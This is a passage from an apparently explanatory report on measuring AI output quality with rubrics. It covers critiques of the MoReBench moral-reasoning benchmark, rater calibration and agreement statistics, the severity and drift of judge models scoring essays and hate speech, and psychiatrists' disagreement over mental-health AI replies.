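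For each case, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria without relying on any particular moral theory. A second expert added missing points, reworded vague ones, questioned the weights and removed criteria that assumed claims many moral philosophers reject. The research team then checked the result. The final set has 23,018 criteria in five dimensions, an average of 23 per case. The last column below gives the average share of criteria that 14 models satisfied in 2025.

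| Dimension | What a good answer does | Share of criteria | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Names the relevant considerations and its own assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Reasons systematically and with support | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | Explains how the considerations bear on one another | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Clarifies the options and their implications | 16.1% | 50.1% |
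| Harmless outcome | Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

These figures concern the models' *thinking traces*, the working that a model writes before its final answer. (For some commercial models, only a summary of the trace was available.) A judge model, GPT-oss-120b, labelled each trace as meeting or failing each criterion. Two human experts who did the same for a sample of answers agreed with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.31 in the disability benchmark. The design probably explains much of the difference. Deciding whether an answer mentions Alex's safety is easier than deciding whether it is harmful, because whoever wrote the rubric has already made most of the value judgement. The judge model matched the human labels less closely. Its F1 score, which counts both false passes and false failures, was 76 out of 100 in the worst of five groups of answers.

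In a blog post also called *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) conclude from the gap between the last dimension and the others that models avoid harm but may be illogical. The format of the criteria may explain part of this gap. In the rubric for the Himalayan case, both harmlessness criteria describe faults, so even an empty answer would satisfy them, but an answer must include something to satisfy a criterion about logic.

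Larger models did not reliably outscore smaller ones from the same family. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models write out steps that large ones take implicitly, and longer traces have more chances to meet a criterion. They therefore publish a second score, which divides the original by the average length in characters and multiplies the result by 1,000. With this score, the largest model came first in four of the five families where it had not done so before. The correction is severe, because an answer half as long with the same marks gets double the score.

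For another 150 cases, experts wrote rubrics for reasoning within a named moral theory. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the first two theories may be more common in academic writing, or that training may favour them.

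The Himalayan rubric still had flaws after two rounds of review. Four of its 20 criteria reward some version of noticing that research conflicts with safety, and together they account for 11 of the rubric's total absolute weight of 51. Another criterion gives two points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, although the case only calls Alex the most reliable.

### Models write the rubrics

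Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underrates the models. They point out that the philosophers listed what a good analysis should contain, whereas the models wrote a single analysis, and an ordinary analysis seldom covers every relevant consideration. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too, and a judge model checked whether each human criterion made the same underlying point as something in the model's rubric. On 100 cases, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the human criteria by weight. The same models' open-ended answers had scored 68% to 72%.

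The models' rubrics also included points that the philosophers had missed. One dilemma concerns a journalist whose favourite band's singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the human rubric included the point that the other band members might be blameless, and only GPT-5.4's included the point that a lifelong fan might be biased. Across 100 cases selected to favour the human side, points unique to the models outnumbered points unique to the humans by 2.26 to 1. Rubric length explains some of this difference. GPT-5.4, which had a ratio of 4.4, wrote about 36 criteria per case, compared with the philosophers' 23. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many as the philosophers and still had a ratio of 1.6.

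The other complaint is about wording. The instructions for MoReBench required criteria that most good answers would meet, not ones tied to a single line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. This process changed 44% of the criteria. For example, one original criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the patient's therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires only that the answer address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options.

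Zhu and Lazar then rescored the existing answers. The average for 13 models rose 18.4 points, from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained at least 16.8. Nearly all of the gain came from the reworded criteria. For five models they examined more closely, scores on those criteria rose from 52–59% to 94–97%, while scores on the unchanged criteria barely moved.

### The models or the instrument?

The experiments are good evidence that models often lost marks because of how a criterion was worded. In a case about a chess academy, one criterion required the answer to consider that stunted thinking would hurt the students' tournament results. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about the AI tutor hindering real learning but did not state the link to tournaments, so it failed the criterion. The omission may reflect a gap in the model's reasoning, or the model may have left an obvious step unstated.

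Zhu and Lazar add that a score of 60% is hard to interpret without scores from people doing the same task. The MoReBench pilot offers a partial comparison, in which the experts' own high-quality arguments averaged only 0.53 and 0.55. The MoReBench paper describes a scale from 0 to 100 but prints a formula that runs from −1 to 1, so 0.53 could mean 53% of the marks or about 77%. Either way, experts trying to write well in 500 words fell far short of full marks, so a similar shortfall in a model is poor evidence of bad moral reasoning.

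The figure of 44% is less secure. In a check on 100 cases, three judge models failed between 30% and 48% of the human criteria, and all three agreed on a failure for only 23.8% of them. All three ranked the human rubrics last out of 15 sources, but this may be because models prefer the way other models write. The philosophers were also told to make each criterion "highly specific to the moral case", which is hard to combine with generality, and Zhu and Lazar checked only for generality.

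The higher scores also don't show that the models reason well. Broader criteria are easier to pass, and after the rewrite the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost level with GPT-5.4 at 89.9. Four small models, with between three and eight billion parameters, also wrote rubrics that covered 81% to 86% of the human criteria, although their open-ended answers scored below 60%. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. The coverage test may also have been lenient, since the judge only had to find a similar point somewhere in a long list. A useful control would be to measure how often the judge finds a human criterion in a rubric written for an unrelated dilemma.

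A more basic objection is that listing considerations is different from weighing them. Zhu and Lazar accept this, and say that the current method cannot test whether a recommendation coheres with the weighing behind it. They still take the rewritten scores as evidence that models can weigh conflicting considerations. This seems too generous, because a yes-or-no criterion can show that an answer discusses a trade-off but not that it resolves the trade-off sensibly. An answer to the Himalayan case could mention every consideration on the list, rank the research grant above Alex's life, and still get full marks, as long as it did not call its choice universally correct or propose leaving Alex behind with a colleague.

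This is partly deliberate, since Chiu and colleagues wanted rubrics that were neutral between defensible conclusions. A rubric that penalised that answer would have to take a position on how much danger to a person a research project can justify. The more neutral a moral rubric is, the less it can assess how well a model weighs considerations. We therefore learn more from the two papers about the rubrics than about the models. Recent models can name most of the considerations that philosophers name, but these rubrics barely test their ability to weigh them.

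### Checking a rubric's validity

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what evaluators measured. Solving olympiad mathematics problems is reasonable evidence that a model can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, claiming that an answer mentions what the experts listed requires little more than an accurate judge, while claiming that a model reasons well about morality requires several further checks.

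*Content validity* is the extent to which the rubric covers the construct. The rubric's writers can match every part of the definition to a criterion, then ask outsiders what is missing. Zhu and Lazar's comparison of human and model rubrics is one such check. It also matters who wrote the criteria. About 83% of the experts who contributed to MoReBench were from the United States, Britain or Canada, and Handoko and colleagues recommend similar studies in other cultures.

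To check *convergent validity*, the clinic could ask doctors to rank a sample of replies without seeing the rubric, then compare their rankings with the rubric scores. Chiu and colleagues scored each model's thinking traces and final answers on the same criteria. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 with the length correction and 0.21 without it, and neither correlation was statistically significant. This is weak agreement for two texts by the same model on the same dilemmas, although thinking traces and final answers may reasonably differ.

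The evidence on *discriminant validity*, or separation from other constructs, is ambiguous. MoReBench scores had correlations between −0.25 and 0.22 with tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference. Handoko and colleagues conclude from this that moral reasoning is a distinct capability. But a score consisting mostly of noise would also correlate weakly with everything, and 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Low correlations would be more persuasive alongside strong convergent evidence. The possibility that scores reflect answer length is more worrying, and evaluators can test it directly by padding some answers with irrelevant text and scoring them again.

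A test of *predictive validity* could build on research that Zhu and Lazar cite, in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. If the judgements of models with higher rubric scores shifted less, the scores would predict something useful about behaviour. If the clinic checks whether high-scoring replies lead patients to seek care in time, it needs to compare patients with similar symptoms. Difficult cases may produce both worse replies and worse outcomes, which would make the rubric seem more predictive than it is.

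## Calibrating raters and measuring their agreement

Even a rubric with good evidence of validity can produce poor scores if raters read it differently. One nurse might think a sentence of sympathy "responds to the patient's fear", while another expects a plan for the nine days before the appointment. *Calibration* gets raters to use the scale in the same way. Examination boards do this routinely because they need many examiners to mark essays alike, and a clinic could copy most of their procedure.

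### How examination boards calibrate raters

Senior examiners first choose *anchor papers*, which are real student answers, and agree on a score for each. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from a large American testing organisation, recommends anchors for every score level and for the different styles of answer that deserve each score. Raters also need examples of odd cases, such as off-topic answers. Several experts should agree on each score, because an anchor with a doubtful score can mislead raters.

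Raters then practise. At OCR, a British exam board, examiners mark practice scripts, discuss the results with their team leaders, and then mark a second set as a test. Cambridge International's *Producing assessments* describes a similar test that every examiner must pass for every component in every exam series. ETS notes that raters who fail are commonly allowed a second attempt, and may be retrained or dismissed if they fail again. *Online standardisation*, a study by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, cites a 2014 report which found that examiners tended to be dissatisfied with doing this training online.

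Checks continue during live marking. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes *seeding*, in which exam boards secretly mix answers with agreed marks into an examiner's work. An examiner who gives a seed a mark far from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain, and the board may correct marks already given. At the exam board AQA, a senior examiner checks the first ten paper scripts and another 15 at the halfway point. In one of ETS's worked cases, about one answer in 20 is a seed and each leader supervises 12 experienced raters. In another, where raters work only once a year, one answer in ten is a seed and each leader supervises six raters.

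Boards also use *double scoring*, in which two raters score the same answer independently. If their scores differ by more than a set amount, another rater scores the answer, which is called *adjudication*. The board then needs a rule for combining the scores. ETS warns that dropping the outlying score is not always wise. If an answer deserves 4 and the three raters give it 2, 5 and 5, the average of all three is 4, but dropping the 2 raises the average to 5.

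Raters may also change how they interpret the criteria over time, which Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, call *rater drift*. Double scoring cannot detect drift if all the raters drift together, because they still agree with one another. In ETS's example, the board therefore mixes 2,000 answers from the past three years into the current batch and compares the new scores with the old. It investigates when the average new score for answers at any original score level differs from that level by more than 0.25 on a five-point scale. This rule can give false alarms at the ends of the scale. Some answers got the lowest mark only because the first rater was too harsh, so the average for that level tends to rise on a second marking even if standards have not changed.

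The qualifying test has another drawback when the construct is value-laden. It checks whether a rater reproduces the senior panel's scores, so it can exclude a nurse who understands the rubric but disagrees with the panel about how much to tell a frightened patient.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Percent agreement*, the share of cases to which two raters give the same score, is easy to understand but does not account for agreement by chance. Suppose two nurses each pass or fail 100 replies in batch A and another 100 in batch B.

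| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the reply | 40 | 80 |
| Both fail the reply | 30 | 5 |
| Only the first nurse passes it | 15 | 7 |
| Only the second nurse passes it | 15 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.505 | 0.781 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.31 |

*Cohen's kappa* works out the allowance from each rater's overall pass rate:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

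Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In batch A each nurse passes 55 replies, so Pₑ is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.505. Kappa is then 0.195 ÷ 0.495, or 0.39. In batch B the nurses pass 87 and 88 replies, so Pₑ is 0.87 × 0.88 + 0.13 × 0.12, or about 0.781. Kappa is then 0.069 ÷ 0.219, or 0.31.

Batch B has higher raw agreement but lower kappa because nearly every reply passes, which puts chance agreement at 78%. The difference matters if the clinic wants to catch bad replies. Of the 20 replies that at least one nurse failed in batch B, both nurses failed only five. In batch A, both failed 30 of the 60 that at least one nurse failed.

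Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as the raters' accuracy, so a low value does not prove that the raters are careless. Suppose two nurses each judge 90% of replies correctly, whether the reply is good or bad, and make their errors independently. They agree on 82% of replies whatever the mix, but their kappa is 0.64 if half the replies are good and only 0.25 if 95% are. Evaluators should therefore publish the full table of both raters' judgements alongside kappa, so that readers can see how often the raters agree on the rare category.

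### Graded scores and larger panels

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 7 and 8 as being as serious as one between 1 and 8. *Weighted kappa* takes the size of the disagreement into account:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(w_ij × O_ij) ÷ Σ(w_ij × E_ij)

O_ij is the share of cases that the first rater scores i and the second scores j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the weight of that disagreement. The usual choice is *quadratic weighted kappa*, where w_ij is (i − j)², so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. This suits ordered scores, but it treats equal gaps as equally serious wherever they fall on the scale. ETS notes that quadratic weighted kappa tends to be lower on scales with few points, so a threshold for acceptable agreement on one rubric may be wrong for another.

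*Krippendorff's alpha* can be used with any number of raters, with missing scores and with different types of scale:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between pairs of scores for the same case. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the scores were paired at random from the whole pool. For the two batches above, alpha is 0.40 and 0.32, almost the same as kappa. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, used alpha to test whether a judge model could replace a human rater on 631 answers by German students. Replacing one person with the best-performing combination of model and prompt maintained or raised agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. But they chose that combination after trying 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, so its result probably overstates how well it would do on new answers.

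The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the cases, and it has two common versions:

ICC for consistency = σ²_case ÷ (σ²_case + σ²_error)

ICC for absolute agreement = σ²_case ÷ (σ²_case + σ²_rater + σ²_error)

Each σ² is a variance, and σ²_rater is the variance due to differences in the raters' severity. Suppose one nurse gives five replies 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a stricter nurse gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The ICC for consistency is 1, because the stricter nurse scores every reply exactly 2 points lower. The ICC for absolute agreement is 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 2), or 0.56. Consistency is enough if the same nurses score every reply and the clinic only wants a ranking. If replies must reach a fixed pass mark, or if different nurses score different replies, the clinic needs absolute agreement.

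The choice of statistic can change how reliable a group of raters appears. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, studied 140 English essays, nearly all by learners, that 80 trained raters had scored on eleven scales. An earlier study had assessed these raters with Cronbach's alpha, which ignores differences in raters' severity and measures the reliability of the whole panel's average score. With 80 raters, this average can be very stable even if individuals differ widely. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures absolute agreement between individual raters, was only 0.17 to 0.30.

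### The many-facet Rasch model

The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* argues that agreement figures like these cannot establish the amount or type of inaccuracy. A kappa of 0.4 might come from one harsh rater, from random error, or from a criterion that everyone finds confusing.

The *many-facet Rasch model* estimates these influences separately. In the standard form, which Peh and colleagues also give, the equation is:

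log(P_k ÷ P_k−1) = θ − λ − δ − τ_k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives a reply k points instead of k − 1. On the right, θ is the quality of the reply, λ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of the criterion, and τ_k the threshold for the step up to k points. The model puts all four on one scale, whose unit is the *logit*.

For example, suppose a reply has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the step from one point to two has a threshold of 0.2. For a lenient nurse with a severity of −0.4, the log-odds of giving two points rather than one are 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.2, or 1.2. If she gives one or two points, the probability that she gives two is 77%. For a strict nurse with a severity of 0.8, the log-odds are zero and the probability is 50%. From many scores, the statistician can estimate both nurses' severity and then calculate the score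 an average rater would have given the reply.

Adjusting scores for raters' severity only works if the raters' cases overlap. If one nurse scores all the weekday replies and another scores all the weekend replies, nobody can tell from the scores whether the second nurse is harsh or the weekend replies are poor. A model also estimates each nurse's severity only relative to the others, so it cannot show whether the whole panel is lenient.

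The model also assumes that a rater is equally severe towards all replies. Analysts check this with fit statistics, which compare a rater's actual scores with those the model predicts. Bannò and colleagues kept only raters whose fit was acceptable on all eleven scales. This left 12 of the 80 raters, and Krippendorff's alpha among them was 0.41 to 0.58. Some of the improvement comes from having selected raters who scored predictably. Some of the other 68 may have had a coherent but different idea of good writing.

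### Correcting human labels

Developers of AI systems often use uncorrected human ratings to train and compare models. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied a Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for a study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries on seven-point scales for factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people, several language models, and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

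The raw agreement figures resemble those for batch B. On factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, but quadratic weighted kappa was only 0.50; for coherence, kappa was 0.31. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the low kappas an artefact of skewed scores, since most raters gave many sevens. But they acknowledge that the skew may mean the raters could not tell the levels apart, in which case the low kappas would fairly describe the ratings.

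Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also showed *centrality*, a preference for the middle of the scale. The Rasch model can detect this if it gives each rater separate thresholds. Widely spaced thresholds are the sign of centrality, because a summary then has to be very good or very bad to get an extreme score. (The paper describes this inconsistently, at one point associating centrality with narrow spacing.)

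A model called T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, but after the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the models compare, because some models had harsher raters than others.

This conclusion is doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount and left the ranking almost unchanged. The analysts also fitted a separate Rasch model for each source, because they could not estimate a version that included the source as a factor. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, so part of the reshuffle may come from the method. The analysts also had no independent measure of quality to check whether the corrected ranking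 is more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept. The estimates of individual raters' habits seem more useful than the new ranking, since a manager can use them to decide whom to retrain and on what.

### Judge models rating hate speech and summaries

Peh and colleagues cite frameworks that treat an automated scorer as one more rater, whose agreement, severity and fairness developers must demonstrate. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this for hate speech, a clearly value-laden construct. They drew on 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Nine language models then answered the same questions about some of the comments.

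All nine were more likely than the median human rater to attribute hateful features to a comment. Relative to this general tendency, they were even more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" but generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. Because these differences run in opposite directions, an overall agreement figure could hide them.

The models also used some of the scales badly. On the question about violence, the thresholds for the five possible answers were out of order, even though the models' Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 looked respectable. Thresholds fall out of order when raters skip intermediate answers, leaving the scale with fewer working levels than its designers intended.

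Irrelevant details also affected the ratings. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose a more hateful category, and for one of them the odds fell by almost half. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human-based scale predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. The human ratings are only a reference point, and people may have their own biases about these groups. But a company that replaced its human moderators with one of these models would change how it treats different groups, even if overall agreement looked good.

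Humans and judge models may also have trouble with different cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to human ratings of 1,600 summaries and to ratings by 17 fairly small judge models. They called a case hard if the ratings were far from the Rasch model's predictions. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of hardness correlated at only 0.15. Judge models had more trouble rating whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, while humans had more trouble rating whether it was coherent. A clinic that sends a reply to a nurse only when its judge models disagree may therefore miss replies that nurses would find hard to score.

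### Twelve judge models and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough test of judge models as raters. It is a preregistered audit, which means fixing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data, but outsiders cannot confirm when Sunkavalli fixed them because Sunkavalli controls the files that record the date. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times, and the audit cost about $460.

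The Brazilian exam has a scale from 0 to 1,000. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a difference in severity of 219 points on the same essays. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 200 points from every score does not change a correlation, so a school that chose a judge by its correlation would learn nothing about its severity.

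The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from essay-correction websites that published no details of the raters, so it is uncertain how far each judge is from a proper human standard. The 219-point gap between the judges does not depend on those scores. The English essays allow a better comparison because two trained people scored each one. Their averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will span a wider range than two people, but the judges also varied 8 to 15 times as much by a measure that allows for this.

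A judge's severity may depend on the wording of the rubric. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The same test in English gave a correlation of only 0.56, below the preregistered criterion of 0.8. Not every judge model is harsh. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on an English assessment.

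Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in quadratic weighted kappa, and chance alone could have produced a reversal as large as 0.107. The result was null, but the test could detect only large effects. Severity matters for an absolute decision such as pass or fail, but the audit did not show that it matters for choosing between judges.

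### More calls or more judges

*Generalizability theory* divides the variation in scores among its sources, then uses the results to predict how reliable other scoring arrangements would be. Sunkavalli's figures for the Brazilian essays were:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 14,552 | 60.2% |
| Judges' overall severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
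| Judges differing over particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Judges differing over particular topics | 245 | 1.0% |
| The same judge differing from one call to the next | 1,877 | 7.8% |

If m judges each score an essay k times, the reliability of their average as an absolute score is:

Reliability = V_essay ÷ (V_essay + V_judge ÷ m + V_call ÷ (m × k))

V_judge is the sum of the three judge components, 7,764. One call to one judge has a reliability of 0.60. Ten calls to the same judge raise this to 0.65, because repetition averages out only the variation between calls, about a fifth of the error. One call to each of four judges gives 0.86. The 0.86 measures only whether another set of similar judges would give similar scores. The twelve judges scored about 88 points below the human reference on average, and a larger panel would reproduce this shared harshness more reliably.

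The figures are much better when they measure only whether a judge agrees with itself. Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. But repeating calls mostly makes a biased score more stable, and the judges were less accurate than these figures suggest. Sunkavalli had predicted that judges would come as close to a human score as a second trained person does, but the best judge did so on only one of the four sets of English essays.

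### Halo

Raters show *halo* when a general impression influences their scores on separate criteria. For example, a nurse who likes the warm tone of a reply may also give it more points for medical accuracy. Halo makes a rubric's separate scores less useful, because the clinic cannot tell which part of a reply needs work. ETS recommends limiting how many answers by the same student one rater scores, partly because a good first answer can raise the marks for the next.

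It is hard to tell whether a rater has judged each aspect of a text separately, since good writers tend to be good at several things. Bannò and colleagues found that when they asked language models only for an overall score, those scores still correlated strongly with the reference scores for separate aspects, such as logic. A judge could therefore appear to assess logic well without assessing it separately. The human reference scores have a similar weakness, because the raters had to give an overall score before they scored the separate aspects.

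One solution is to fit a Rasch model and check whether a rater's remaining errors on different criteria are correlated. Sunkavalli's preregistered comparison using this method suggested that judge models showed more halo than trained humans, with an average correlation of 0.26 against 0.15. But it compared judges on the Portuguese essays with humans on the English ones. In a later check on two sets of the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. There is better evidence that scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces halo. When six of the cheaper judges did this, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

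### New versions and anchor essays

Human raters' severity drifts over time, but a judge model's severity can change overnight if a company replaces the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, whereas Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The other three changes were −71, +45 and −19 points. A school that upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see a large fall in scores even if the second group wrote just as well. One model's provider also withdrew Sunkavalli's access to it during the study.

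Agreement with humans changed along with severity in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same. Someone monitoring only agreement might therefore notice a problem, but would not learn which way the scores had moved or by how much. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays with both versions detects four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a shift of 19 points, takes about 100 essays.

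Anchor papers also help correct severity. The simplest correction is to have a judge score some essays that humans have already scored, calculate the average difference, and add it to all the judge's later scores. In an exploratory analysis outside the preregistered plan, this reduced the judges' typical error on new essays from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100. A straight-line adjustment, which also stretches or compresses the scale, reduced it to 154.

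The effect on pass or fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, the most severe of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Correcting its scores with 100 anchors reduced this to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges is fit to make such decisions unassisted. The judges had to give a score without first writing out any reasoning, and none came from OpenAI or Google, so other models or methods might do better.

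A constant correction leaves some of the error partly because severity can vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the four English sets, judges were harsher towards strong essays than weak ones, but on another set they were harsher towards weak essays. Judges and humans also disagree about which of two essays is better, and adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change how the judges rank them.

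## Disagreement that calibration does not remove

If raters still rank the same answers differently after training and statistical correction, they may have misread some of the answers, or they may hold different values. More training helps only with misreading, so institutions need to know why their raters disagree.

### Error, ambiguity and values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement about whether AI responses are safe. An *operational failure* is a mistake in carrying out the task, such as labelling the user's dangerous question instead of the reply. *Policy ambiguity* means the guidelines do not settle the case, as when a reply refuses to give an answer but explains how to search for it. *Value pluralism* means raters have different values, for example about whether factual information on sexual behaviour is acceptable.

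*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates a rater's interpretation from measurement error. In a simple additive version, the score that rater i gives to answer j is:

score_ij = μ_j + δ_ij + error_ij

Here μ_j is the part of the judgement that raters share, δ_ij is the rater's departure from it, and the error is inconsistency in expressing that judgement. One score per rater cannot separate δ_ij from the error. If the rater scores the same answer again weeks later, δ_ij should stay roughly the same while the error changes. A stable departure may reflect a difference in values, but *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) also lists ambiguous instructions and personal quirks among the causes of systematic disagreement.

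Another check is to ask the same raters a more factual question about the same material. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people labelled 100 moral dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person described (kappa 0.92), but much less about which action was preferable (kappas of about 0.32 to 0.36). Careless reading would probably have lowered all these figures.

Pure error may account for a fairly small part of the disagreement between raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI answers. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. The rest could include both ambiguity and conflicts of value.

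### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, make the stronger claim that some disagreement between experts is irreducible. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and four AI models answered each one. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rubric, discussing its anchor points and practising on other examples. Each then scored all 360 responses on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

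| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
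| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The ICC here measures absolute agreement between single raters, and Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor. They report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm. On average, the three scores lay 0.60 points from their mean for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD, though responses about hallucinations showed marginally more disagreement than those about suicide (0.602 against 0.598). The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

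In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed a response that could not hurt anyone. B cared most about engagement, because a safe but cold reply might make the user close the chat and never seek help. C emphasised cultural context and wanted the AI to state its limits.

Their views differed most clearly on boundaries. C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. C told the interviewer that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both positions are defensible, and the disagreement is more about what an AI owes its users than about what these responses contained.

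### Other explanations for the low agreement

Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and they call for replication with other panels. The study is much weaker evidence that the disagreement is irreducible. Each approach was represented by only one psychiatrist, so nobody can separate the effect of the approach from that person's habits. The psychiatrists also explained their scores after giving them, and people can find principled reasons for scores that came from habit.

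Constant differences in severity explain only part of the low ICC. On boundaries, the variance of the three averages is about 0.82, while the variance across responses is only about 0.5 for A's scores and about 0.2 for C's. Removing the constant gaps would probably raise the ICC from 0.09 to between 0.2 and 0.3, which would still be poor.

Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but a constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative. Suppose one nurse gives four replies 4, 4, 5 and 5, and another gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3. The nurses rank the replies identically, but alpha, calculated from squared differences, is −0.4 because the two scores for each reply are further apart than scores paired at random are on average. The ICC for boundaries was also slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists' scores tended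 weakly to rise and fall together.

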